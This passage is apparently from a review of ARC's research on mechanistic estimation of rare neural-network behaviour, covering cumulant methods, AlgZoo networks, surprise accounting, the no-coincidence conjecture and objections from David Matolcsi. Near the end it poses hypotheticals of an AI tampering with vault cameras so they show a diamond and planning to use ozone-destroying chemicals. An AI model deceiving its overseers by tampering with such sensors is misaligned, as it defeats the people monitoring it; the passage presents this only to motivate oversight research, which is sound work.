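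The method still relies on heuristic assumptions about shape and independence. Parulekar and Liu tested these assumptions by changing them on 12 targets for the two-layer model with hexadecimal text, the hardest distribution. One of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with the Student-t distribution, compared with 11 with a Gaussian. When they let the coordinates take extreme values together instead of independently, no estimate was that low. The sample is small, but the difference between the Gaussian and Student-t results is too large to attribute to chance.

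Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. QLD tends to overestimate, so it has the lower loss when underestimates are much worse than overestimates. It is also 300 to 400 times faster per target. The true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest targets, since an event of probability one in a billion should occur only about four times in 2³² runs. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD on the symmetric loss, though it stayed ahead when they gave rarer targets more weight.

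### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Most other recent work addresses a different problem: estimating how often a model that chooses its words at random will give a certain kind of response to a fixed prompt. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights to make the rare response more common, then correct for the change by importance sampling. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to find the new weights. They also mention that Cao and colleagues have made estimates in Wu and Hilton's original setting more efficient.

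In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations only to direct the sampling. They start many responses at once, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished responses by their activations. They then copy responses in groups that have few and remove some from crowded groups, using weights to keep each group's total probability the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they choose the groups. If the activations poorly predict which responses will end badly, the method needs more samples, but it avoids the kind of bias that remained in QLD even with more samples.

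## Trained networks, where the discarded terms can carry the behaviour

Wu and Hilton's experiment used trained weights, but ARC's theorems cover only random ones. In a wide random network, the random signs of the weights keep most higher-order cumulants small, so Wu and colleagues could discard them. Training doesn't choose signs at random. It usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the network's loss (its average error on the training task). If a high-order dependence between neurons lowers the loss, training will tend to strengthen it.

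In a network of width 256, a third-order cumulant of three different neurons is a sum of 256 terms, each about 1/4,096 in size. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel and the sum is about 1/256. If training gives all the terms the same sign, the sum is 1/16, which is as large as a typical covariance in the random network. An algorithm that selects what to keep based on sizes under random weights would then discard some of the largest terms. ARC accepts that its algorithm would need some way to identify which cumulants to track after training.

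### A wide network with one trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second-layer weights v, which combine the hidden neurons into one number, f(x). A final activation function turns f(x) into the output. The inputs are standard Gaussians, and the estimator has to match sampling for every v.

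A wide enough hidden layer can approximate many functions, including some whose cumulants grow with their order. Suppose a network has one input x and tanh hidden neurons, and training has brought f close to x³ − 3x. Then f has mean 0, variance 6 and a third-order cumulant of 0, but its fourth-order cumulant is 3,240 and its sixth-order cumulant is over 11 million. If f is rescaled to have variance 1, the fourth- and sixth-order cumulants are still 90 and about 52,000.

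If the final activation function is a ReLU, the true average output is 0.755. Treating f as Gaussian gives 0.977, which is 29 per cent too high. Adding the fourth-order correction, which improves estimates for random networks, changes the estimate to −2.69, which is impossible because a ReLU's output is never negative. In the worst case, the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones, which is also why ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on this problem.

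ARC instead starts from the Hermite expansion of f as a function of all its inputs. The coefficients of the degree-d part form a d-dimensional table, or tensor, with one entry for each choice of d inputs. With n₀ inputs, this tensor has n₀ᵈ entries. ARC calls these tensors ש-tensors, after the Hebrew letter shin. They determine every cumulant of f, and those cumulants determine the average output.

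To compute a cumulant from the tensors, we draw each copy of a degree-d tensor as a dot with d loose ends. For the fourth-order cumulant, we draw four dots and join every loose end to one on a different dot, so that all four dots are connected. Each way of doing this gives a tensor network, whose value is a sum of products of tensor entries, and the cumulant is the sum of these values over all the networks. For x³ − 3x, each dot has three loose ends and there are 3,240 ways to join them, which gives the figure above. With one input, each way contributes exactly 1. With 100 inputs, each of the six joins is a sum over 100 values, so evaluating one network in the most obvious way means adding 10¹² products.

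The two remaining problems are finding the tensors and adding up the networks. ARC solves the first by supplying the tensors as advice. The advice is allowed to be about as long as the list of trained weights, so with 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons it can include tensors up to degree three. ARC finds that this length is enough whenever the sampler the estimate has to match uses fewer samples than there are hidden neurons.

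The tensors don't seem to fit ARC's formal statement, which fixes the advice before drawing the first-layer weights, because they depend on those weights as well as on v. They fit ARC's second version of the problem better, in which an algorithm reads the full record of training to produce the advice. ARC believes it can learn the tensors alongside gradient descent in that version.

The second problem was still open when ARC described this work in 2025. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to add up the networks by brute force. For a layer that is large but not enormous, ARC was looking for faster ways to evaluate networks and a test for which ones are too small to matter. The finished algorithm would probably be complicated, so ARC wasn't sure it would beat sampling in practice. The setting is also narrow, because only one layer is trained and the inputs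 are Gaussian.

### Training on an estimate

A little experimental evidence comes from mechanistic distillation, in which Wu and colleagues trained a small student network to imitate a random teacher by lowering a mechanistic estimate of the loss. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Both networks had four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between the teacher's output A and the student's output B, which equals

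(E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

To estimate the covariance, they treated the two networks as one network with 24 neurons per layer, gave both halves the same input, and ran covariance propagation on the combined network. They took 256 gradient steps with each method and tuned the step size separately for each.

One reason they suggest for the shortfall is that the student stops being random as it learns. Under the formula, a small error in the covariance could then cause a much larger relative error in the loss. The average variance of an output in the experiment was 0.23. Suppose A and B both have this variance, their means agree, and their covariance is 0.20. The loss is 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06. An estimator that puts the covariance at 0.21 gets a loss of 0.04, so an error of 5 per cent in the covariance becomes an error of a third in the loss. This relative error grows as the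 student gets closer to the teacher.

Gradient descent may also increase the estimate's error, because it can lower the estimated loss either by improving the student or by moving to weights for which the estimate is too low.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to training. The networks were very narrow for their depth, which makes the method less accurate even with random weights, and the shortfall was small. Still, Wu and colleagues don't think the present method would work well throughout training.

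### Networks with a few hundred weights

One can also train every layer but keep the network tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of simple algorithmic task. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, updating its hidden neurons with the same weights at every step.

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of independent standard Gaussians. After reading each number x, the network replaces its hidden values h with ReLU(Wh + wx), where W is a weight matrix and w is a weight vector. After the last number, another weight matrix turns the hidden values into a score for each position, and the network picks the position with the highest score. ARC wants a mechanistic estimate of how often that answer is right.

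| Hidden neurons, sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 10 | 99.99% | much more efficient |
| 4, 3 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly equal |
| 16, 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no adequate estimate |

The smallest network's task is to pick the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. ARC found weights that do this perfectly. With those weights, the hidden neurons' final values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the score for the first position is x₁ − x₀, which is positive exactly when x₀ is smaller.

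The trained weights have the same pattern of signs but slightly different sizes. The network adds no constants, so doubling both inputs doubles both scores, and the answer depends only on the direction of the point (x₀, x₁) from the origin. ARC divides these directions into six wedges. Within each, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four wedges, comparing the two coefficients is enough to prove that the network is right. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, and their coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore gives wrong answers in two thin slivers beside that line. Together the slivers cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, or about one direction in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Getting this much information by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

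The same approach quickly needs much more computation as networks grow. Each ReLU is either on or off at each step, so the smallest network has at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns to check, the next has up to 2¹² = 4,096, and the largest has up to 2¹⁶⁰. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. It produced two estimates, which use different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

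For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function, as most interpretability researchers do. Two of the sixteen neurons track the largest number so far: one holds the maximum up to the previous step (or zero, if every number was negative), and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. After the network reads 2, 5 and 3, they hold about 5 and 0. Three more neurons compare the latest number with the maximum of the sequence, but two of them leave one earlier number out of that maximum. This is useful because, when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

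ARC built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is 99 per cent accurate. But this doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons and gets 4.7 per cent of sequences wrong. ARC has accounted for five of those neurons, and most of the other eleven have dense connections that don't fit a simple description. Even for the five, ARC's descriptions are approximate, and it hasn't worked out how the approximation errors affect the answer. Rounding the weights makes the network easier to understand, but it may remove the details that determine which sequences the network gets wrong, and an accuracy estimate has to count those mistakes.

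Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network takes so little computation. One run needs about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs need about 29 million, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly. Those 10,000 runs estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one, a major research breakthrough.

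ARC has set this as an open challenge. Since a method could get one network right by luck, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions. Retraining the network from different random starting points would be a better test but would take more compute.

Recurrence, as well as training, may make these networks hard. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because using the same weights at every step can create structure that independent weights almost never would. The failure on the 432-parameter network therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training. It does show that both the algorithms and the people studying a network can fail even when the network is tiny by any practical standard.

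### Counting surprise

Comparing error with computation shows whether an estimate is useful, but not whether the explanation behind it is complete. For that, ARC uses a second score, which it introduced in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The score counts bits. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and an event with probability 1/8 carries three. The formula is

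total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts the choices and coincidences that the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is given the explanation, and a lower total is better.

ARC's example is a boolean circuit with eight inputs that always returns TRUE. The circuit has two halves that take the same inputs, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates. A final OR gate combines their outputs. Without an explanation, a TRUE output for any one of the 256 possible input combinations is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads.

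| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also how the AND and OR gates match up | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the second row, the two halves are treated as independent, so the OR returns TRUE three-quarters of the time, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75). The third row adds a regular relationship between the NOT gates in the two halves, which takes 15 bits to describe, one for each pair of places where a NOT gate could be. This relationship implies a correlation of −0.125 between the halves, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The last row adds that every AND in one half matches an OR in the other, which takes 7 bits to describe. One half is then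 the negation of the other, as "A and B" is of "not A or not B", so one of them is always true.

ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it, so there is no reason to expect an explanation below 23 bits. In general, ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour.

For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for checking ten signs and four sizes among the weights, 4 bits for the four wedges that need one comparison each, and 22 bits for two near-equalities between coefficients, each holding to one part in 2¹¹. Almost no surprise remains to be added, so the total is 40 bits. ARC says this plausibly matches the selection that training applied, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC is less sure that its understanding of the 32-parameter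 network is complete.

The word "plausibly" is needed because ARC didn't measure how many bits of selection training applied. The only firm limit is the number of bits needed to write down the weights. That limit still rules out an explanation that checks every on-off pattern of a deep network one by one. Such an explanation would accumulate far more surprise than the limit allows, so it can't count as complete even if it gives the right accuracy.

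Surprise accounting also accepts a table of facts as an explanation of a network that has memorised them, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise. ARC once planned to find explanations automatically, by using gradient descent to lower this total while the network trained. The circuit suggests that such a search could get stuck. Finding the pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although it is a necessary step towards removing 84 more bits, so a search that follows immediate improvement might never take it. ARC now concentrates on an estimate's error relative to the computation used, which it finds easier to work with and more relevant to estimating rare events.

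### A proof and an estimate for the same network

Some researchers have tried to prove how accurate a trained network is rather than estimate it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which ARC supported, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to output the largest of k numbers, then constructed several proofs that each give a lower bound on its accuracy.

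The proofs differ in length and in how tight a bound they give. At one extreme, a proof checks every input and gives the exact accuracy. For a list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that means checking about 16.8 million inputs, and each further number multiplies the total by 64. At the other extreme, a proof of almost no length shows that the accuracy is at least zero. The useful proofs lie in between, and shorten the work by exploiting how the network operates. ARC concludes that shorter proofs with good bounds do seem to contain more insight into the network, but that the best available bound gets steadily looser as the proofs get shorter.

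The bounds get looser because a proof has to allow for the worst way the parts of the network could interact, even when the interactions are accidental. Suppose the right answer leads by 1, and 100 other small effects each add or subtract 0.05. In the worst case they total −5 and the network is wrong, so a proof that uses only their sizes cannot guarantee the right answer. If their signs are unrelated, their total has a standard deviation of 0.5 and outweighs the lead only about 2 per cent of the time, so a heuristic estimate of the accuracy would be about 98 per cent.

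Gabriel Wu drafted a heuristic estimate of this kind for the transformer that finds the largest number. It roughly follows one of the proofs in the paper, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the results are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are. This is an improvement, but the comparison favours the estimate, since a lower bound only has to be below the true accuracy. If the small effects turn out to work together, the bound would still be correct but the estimate would be wrong, and nothing in the calculation would show it.

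ARC thinks proofs are unworkable for large networks in the long run. It points out that interpretability researchers already make unproved assumptions of the same type. When they find a curve-detecting neuron that feeds another curve-detecting neuron, they assume no third neuron cancels the effect, unless someone has found one.

### Learning the structure as training creates it

As a remedy, ARC proposes collecting advice while the network trains, a version of the matching sampling principle it calls "train and explain". Every training algorithm should have a matching explaining algorithm that receives the same random choices, takes about as long, and produces advice that lets the estimator match sampling on average over training runs. Running both might take twice as much compute as ordinary training. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, where its results on random networks are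 the base case and the missing step is a way to update the advice after each change to the weights.

Observing how a network was produced can reveal facts that its finished weights don't. Suppose someone draws a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. If the averages follow a bell curve, the chosen network will be nearly five standard deviations above a typical one. Its weights contain no structure that explains this, so an estimator given only the weights will treat it as typical. An algorithm that tracks the selection can identify the network as an extreme case.

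The estimator can't check such a report. ARC accepts this because its accuracy guarantee is an average over training runs and doesn't depend on the estimator verifying anything. Advice that the estimator could check would multiply the computation required by the length of the description of the weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

To determine what the advice should contain, Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part. They take the idea from Terence Tao's work on the primes. It resembles Granville's correction to Cramér's model, which builds in divisibility by small primes and treats the rest as random. For a network, the advice would describe a more structured distribution from which the actual weights look like a typical draw.

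A layer of 256 neurons might, for example, consist of 128 neurons with random weights and 128 with the same weights but opposite signs. Such a layer is typical of drawing 128 neurons at random and adding a negated copy of each, though 256 independent draws would almost never produce it. An estimator given that advice could treat each pair together, as was necessary for the two-neuron network with a = ReLU(z) and b = ReLU(−z), and then apply the methods for random weights to what is left.

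ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. A network could begin by passing some of its weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The weights might then look random while the important structure is in the function's output. The advice would have to describe that output instead, and there is no general rule yet for where in a computation to look.

Winer of ARC also considers AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, determines every weight in the network. That program describes the network completely but takes far too long to run. Winer suggests that good advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand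 a single non-trivial problem of this type. Winer thinks that solving some simple examples would be a major advance and that continued failure to do so would be a serious warning sign.

Mechanistic estimates are still far from working on large trained models. In *Returning to ARC*, from the summer of 2026, Paul Christiano gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solving randomly generated mathematics problems. Researchers can measure how often it succeeds, but they cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. ARC's plan will work only if finding an explanation of a trained network is not much harder than training it. Christiano, who now runs ARC, gives this a less than even chance of being true. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.

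## Whether every failed assumption has an explanation that can be found

ARC's plan to collect advice during training works only if surprising behaviour in a network has an explanation and an algorithm can find it without using much more computation than training did. ARC is confident that explanations exist but much less confident that an algorithm can find them within that limit.

Winer of ARC calls some of the standard heuristic arguments extremely flawed, but ARC claims that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a more sophisticated one accounts for the failure. For neighbouring primes, the more sophisticated argument is that one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. An estimator that receives this argument as advice can correct its estimate.

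### Coincidences with reasons

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. Eric Neyman illustrates this no-coincidence principle with the digits of π in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the total in the long run, although nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11 per cent instead, someone should be able to explain why, even without a proof.

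Chebyshev's bias is a real example. Of the odd primes below 1,000, 80 leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and 87 leave remainder 3, though one might expect the two kinds to be equally common. Remainder 3 stays ahead most of the time as the limit rises. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1. Roughly speaking, primes and prime squares taken together are split equally between the two remainders, so fewer primes leave remainder 1. Mathematicians accept this kind of explanation, but they can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

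The principle doesn't cover coincidences that chance would produce. Hilton considers possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and should each occur 1 per cent of the time. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should occur by chance. Only a much larger number would need an explanation.

### A property that random circuits should almost never have

To make the principle precise, Neyman uses reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit has an inverse, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

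There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. Presuming independence, the probability that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should give outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The probability that none of them give such an output is about 10^(−455,000).

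The true probability is much higher, because a circuit of limited size can't be a truly random function. ARC suggests drawing circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits. For n = 20, there are about 10^70,000 equally likely ways to draw one, so if even one of them has property P, the probability is at least 10^(−70,000). One circuit with the property flips every bit, which turns zeros at the end of the input into ones. The presumption of independence fails completely for this circuit, for a reason that is easy to see.

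ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a reason that someone could write down briefly and check quickly. In precise terms, there is a verification algorithm V that receives a reversible circuit C and an advice string π. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length, and it meets two conditions:

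- For every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Either condition would be trivial alone, since V could accept everything or reject everything.

V is like a proof checker, but ARC allows it some mistakes because some reasons only make property P plausible. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. When the input ends in n zeros, only n of the scrambled bits can vary, which leaves 2ⁿ cases. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property, and the only structure it can use is the n unchanged bits, so it will probably also accept similar circuits that lack the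 property.

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that whenever a satisfiability problem has no solution, a short and easily checked proof shows this, which most complexity theorists doubt. To see the connection, take any boolean circuit D with n inputs and build a reversible circuit that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when D(x) = 1. The reversible circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never returns 1. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable" here where it should have "unsatisfiable".)

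ARC first tried simpler versions, including one about ordinary circuits that return 1 on every input. But deep random circuits often return the same value for every input, so a constant output of 1 is no coincidence, and a verifier could test for it without any advice by running the circuit a few times. By contrast, testing for property P by sampling would take about 2ⁿ runs.

There is little evidence for or against the conjecture. Neyman reports that ARC generated some small reversible circuits using a method a commenter had suggested, and could immediately see why they had property P. But such reasons are easier to find in small circuits than in large ones. ARC also suspects that, if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance.

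Even if the conjecture is true, ARC would still have work to do, because the verifier might not rely on anything we would recognise as structure, and the conjecture doesn't cover how to find π. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

### Random networks as a test case

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. This version requires networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, as they are for random reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore fix the inputs and average over random weights, whereas Wu and colleagues fix the weights and average over inputs.

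Dunbar and Aaronson considered very wide networks whose weights keep the variance at 1 in every layer. They assumed that the inputs all have the same length and that none is a multiple of another. They found that if the activation function σ is nonlinear and its average over a standard Gaussian is zero, the correlation between the outputs on two inputs shrinks exponentially with depth. If the average isn't zero, the correlation settles at a positive value.

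The Hermite expansion shows why. Let aₖ be the coefficient of the k-th Hermite polynomial in σ. If two inputs have correlation ρ at one layer, their correlation at the next is

(a₀² + a₁²·ρ + 2a₂²·ρ² + 6a₃²·ρ³ + …) / E[σ²].

When ρ = 0, only a₀² remains in the numerator, where a₀ is the average of σ. For ReLU, a₀ is 0.399, so even uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 one layer later. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU removes this term, and tanh lacks it because its average is already zero. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the following values.

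| Activation function | Start | 1 layer later | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| ReLU minus 0.399 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

With plain ReLU, the correlation approaches 1, so a deep random network gives nearly the same output for all these inputs. It would not be surprising if such a network never gave an output with every entry negative. With the shifted ReLU or tanh, the network behaves more like a random function, so if a pattern never appeared among many outputs, its absence would need an explanation.

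Dunbar and Aaronson state their conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The property they treat as surprising is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so presuming independence, about 37 per cent of random networks have this property. No verifier can accept all of those and also reject 99 per cent of random networks. Requiring only half of the n output entries to be negative in the forbidden pattern would fix this, because about 2^(n/2) inputs should then give that pattern.

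Even then, sufficient independence between the outputs would be an assumption. The theorem covers a fixed list of inputs as the width grows, not 2ⁿ inputs at once, and it relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. Dunbar and Aaronson also note that they show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas in random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

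### Whether more arguments make an estimate more reliable

Even when good arguments exist, giving some of them to an estimator doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues defined a heuristic estimator as an algorithm that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate, which ARC now writes as G(Y | Π). They wanted it to run fast and to formalise the presumption of independence. Two of the other properties they wanted have held up since:

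- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- Respect for proofs: once the estimator has a proof that Y is at least zero, its estimate is never negative, whatever further arguments it receives.

These don't settle how the estimator should behave, because some unreasonable estimators have both properties.

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* (2024) gives a simple example of how arguments should change an estimate. The task is to add up the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once the estimator has all twenty digits, it gives the exact answer, 78.

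The digit of √101 was correct, but using it moved the estimate further from 78, just as using the correct covariance made the estimate worse in the two-neuron network.

Selectively chosen arguments can distort the estimate much more, as they could with the sum of a million signs. Revealing only the nine digits that are 5 or higher would raise the estimate to 109.5, and revealing only the other eleven would lower it to 58.5.

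ARC also looked for a way to formalise the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. It did most of this work in 2023 and published it in 2024. Its first formal version, iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

For example, an estimator given only the digit of √101 should predict that its estimate will still be 90.5 after it receives the digit of √102.

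An estimator could satisfy this rule trivially by detecting when it is estimating its own later output and returning its present estimate. The rule also doesn't help much in designing an estimator, because even its simplest cases involve the estimator's own code.

ARC therefore tried a more objective requirement, called accuracy, which concerns the estimator's actual errors over a family of problems. An estimate is accurate with respect to a quantity X if

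E[(Y − G(Y | Π))·X] = 0.

Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, so it isn't accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ corrects it. In general, linear regression finds how much of each quantity to add, provided someone can calculate the coefficients.

This calculation is infeasible for one of ARC's two test problems, which is to find the average product of n correlated Gaussians with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways to pair up the variables. There are 3 ways for four variables and about 655 million for twenty. A computer can add up certain large parts of this sum quickly, and combining two such parts into one estimate would be useful. But any fast method for finding the exact regression coefficients would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly. ARC doesn't know whether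 a fast method could approximate them.

The other test problem is estimating the permanent of a table from its row sums, column sums or overall total. For the table with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), the permanent is 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8, and the three estimates are 9, 9 and about 10.1. Combining them by regression can give a negative answer for a table with no negative entries. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the estimate from the total avoids this, and here it gives exactly 8. But this rule isn't accurate, in ARC's sense, over any natural distribution of tables. ARC concluded that accuracy was the wrong requirement, but left open how to state correctly that errors should be unpredictable.

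### Objections from a former ARC researcher

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi raises broader objections. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt that its plan could work. He finds the goal of creating a formal language for all heuristic arguments in mathematics frightening, since mathematicians have long used such arguments without creating one.

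Matolcsi also finds the no-coincidence principle dubious. ARC's researchers found simple heuristic arguments for nearly all the famous results they looked at, but not for the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that for every n that is a multiple of four, there is an n × n table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true.

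The presumption of independence suggests otherwise. Treating each pair of rows as independent gives an expected count of about 10^(−789) such tables of size 64. Yet one exists, because four copies of a table of size 32, with all the signs reversed in one copy, form a table of size 64. This construction explains why the estimate fails at size 64, but it doesn't cover every multiple of four. ARC's principle implies that the conjecture is either false, or true for a simple reason nobody has found. Matolcsi calls this awkward for a belief that an alignment plan is built on.

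Matolcsi's biggest worry was that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. The early language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation of the network has to treat this as a brute fact. But an explanation that also treated "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact would be useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which behaviours an explanation may treat as brute facts.

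In a 2026 reply, ARC accepts brute facts only about data from an unknown source, such as human writing, and not about computation. ARC was once willing to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. It now believes its methods should predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than playing out games would. The brute facts it still accepts should be as simple as possible. For example, it is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

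The reply makes ARC's plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer blame brute facts if the plan fails on a purely computational task. The problem remains for models trained on real data, and one ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment can avoid it.

Matolcsi also worried about wasted effort. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity connects them. A search that rewards deep explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

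ARC answers that it now wants a single explanation of everything training built into a network, instead of choosing what to explain. For a network with a trillion weights, this explanation would contain about a trillion numbers. The estimator would work out accidental details itself, and more of them the longer it ran. Nobody would choose the explanation to suit a particular question, so there would also be less opportunity to mislead the estimator with selected arguments. However, ARC says a very specific question might still need its own advice.

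Another objection is that an explanation can be too shallow. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault filmed by cameras. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains why they show one, but it applies equally to an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. Still, explanations that rely on competence and goals are hard to avoid. Most people expect to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and stocking it is their job, not because they know how the food gets there. ARC agrees that if an AI builds another AI to do its work, nobody can be sure the new one is aligned.

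Matolcsi says a single method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would change his mind. He would be extremely impressed, and it would give him hope for more realistic cases. ARC hasn't produced such a method for its AlgZoo networks.

### Structure that nobody can find afterwards

An explanation can exist and still be infeasible to find. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two equally long programs behave identically, no fast method can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Winer of ARC accepts that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, the usual kinds of mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case.

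A scrambled circuit doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because the advice for it could consist of the original circuit, the reason that circuit has property P, and the random numbers the scrambler used. A verifier could then repeat the scrambling and check that it produces the same scrambled circuit. But only someone with a record of the scrambling could supply that advice.

ARC plans to address this by collecting advice while the network trains, so that any fact the model learns also enters the advice. For example, if a model learned that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, the estimator would have that information too. Its estimate of the risk of catastrophe should then rise if the model planned to use those chemicals. Winer thinks one can probably extract all such facts from the training process, although cryptography suggests that extracting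 them from the finished model would be infeasible.

The response requires access to training from the beginning, but Matolcsi points out that a company might be adjusting a base model it trained years earlier. He believes ARC accepts that this could make its plan fail, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### The cost of finding explanations

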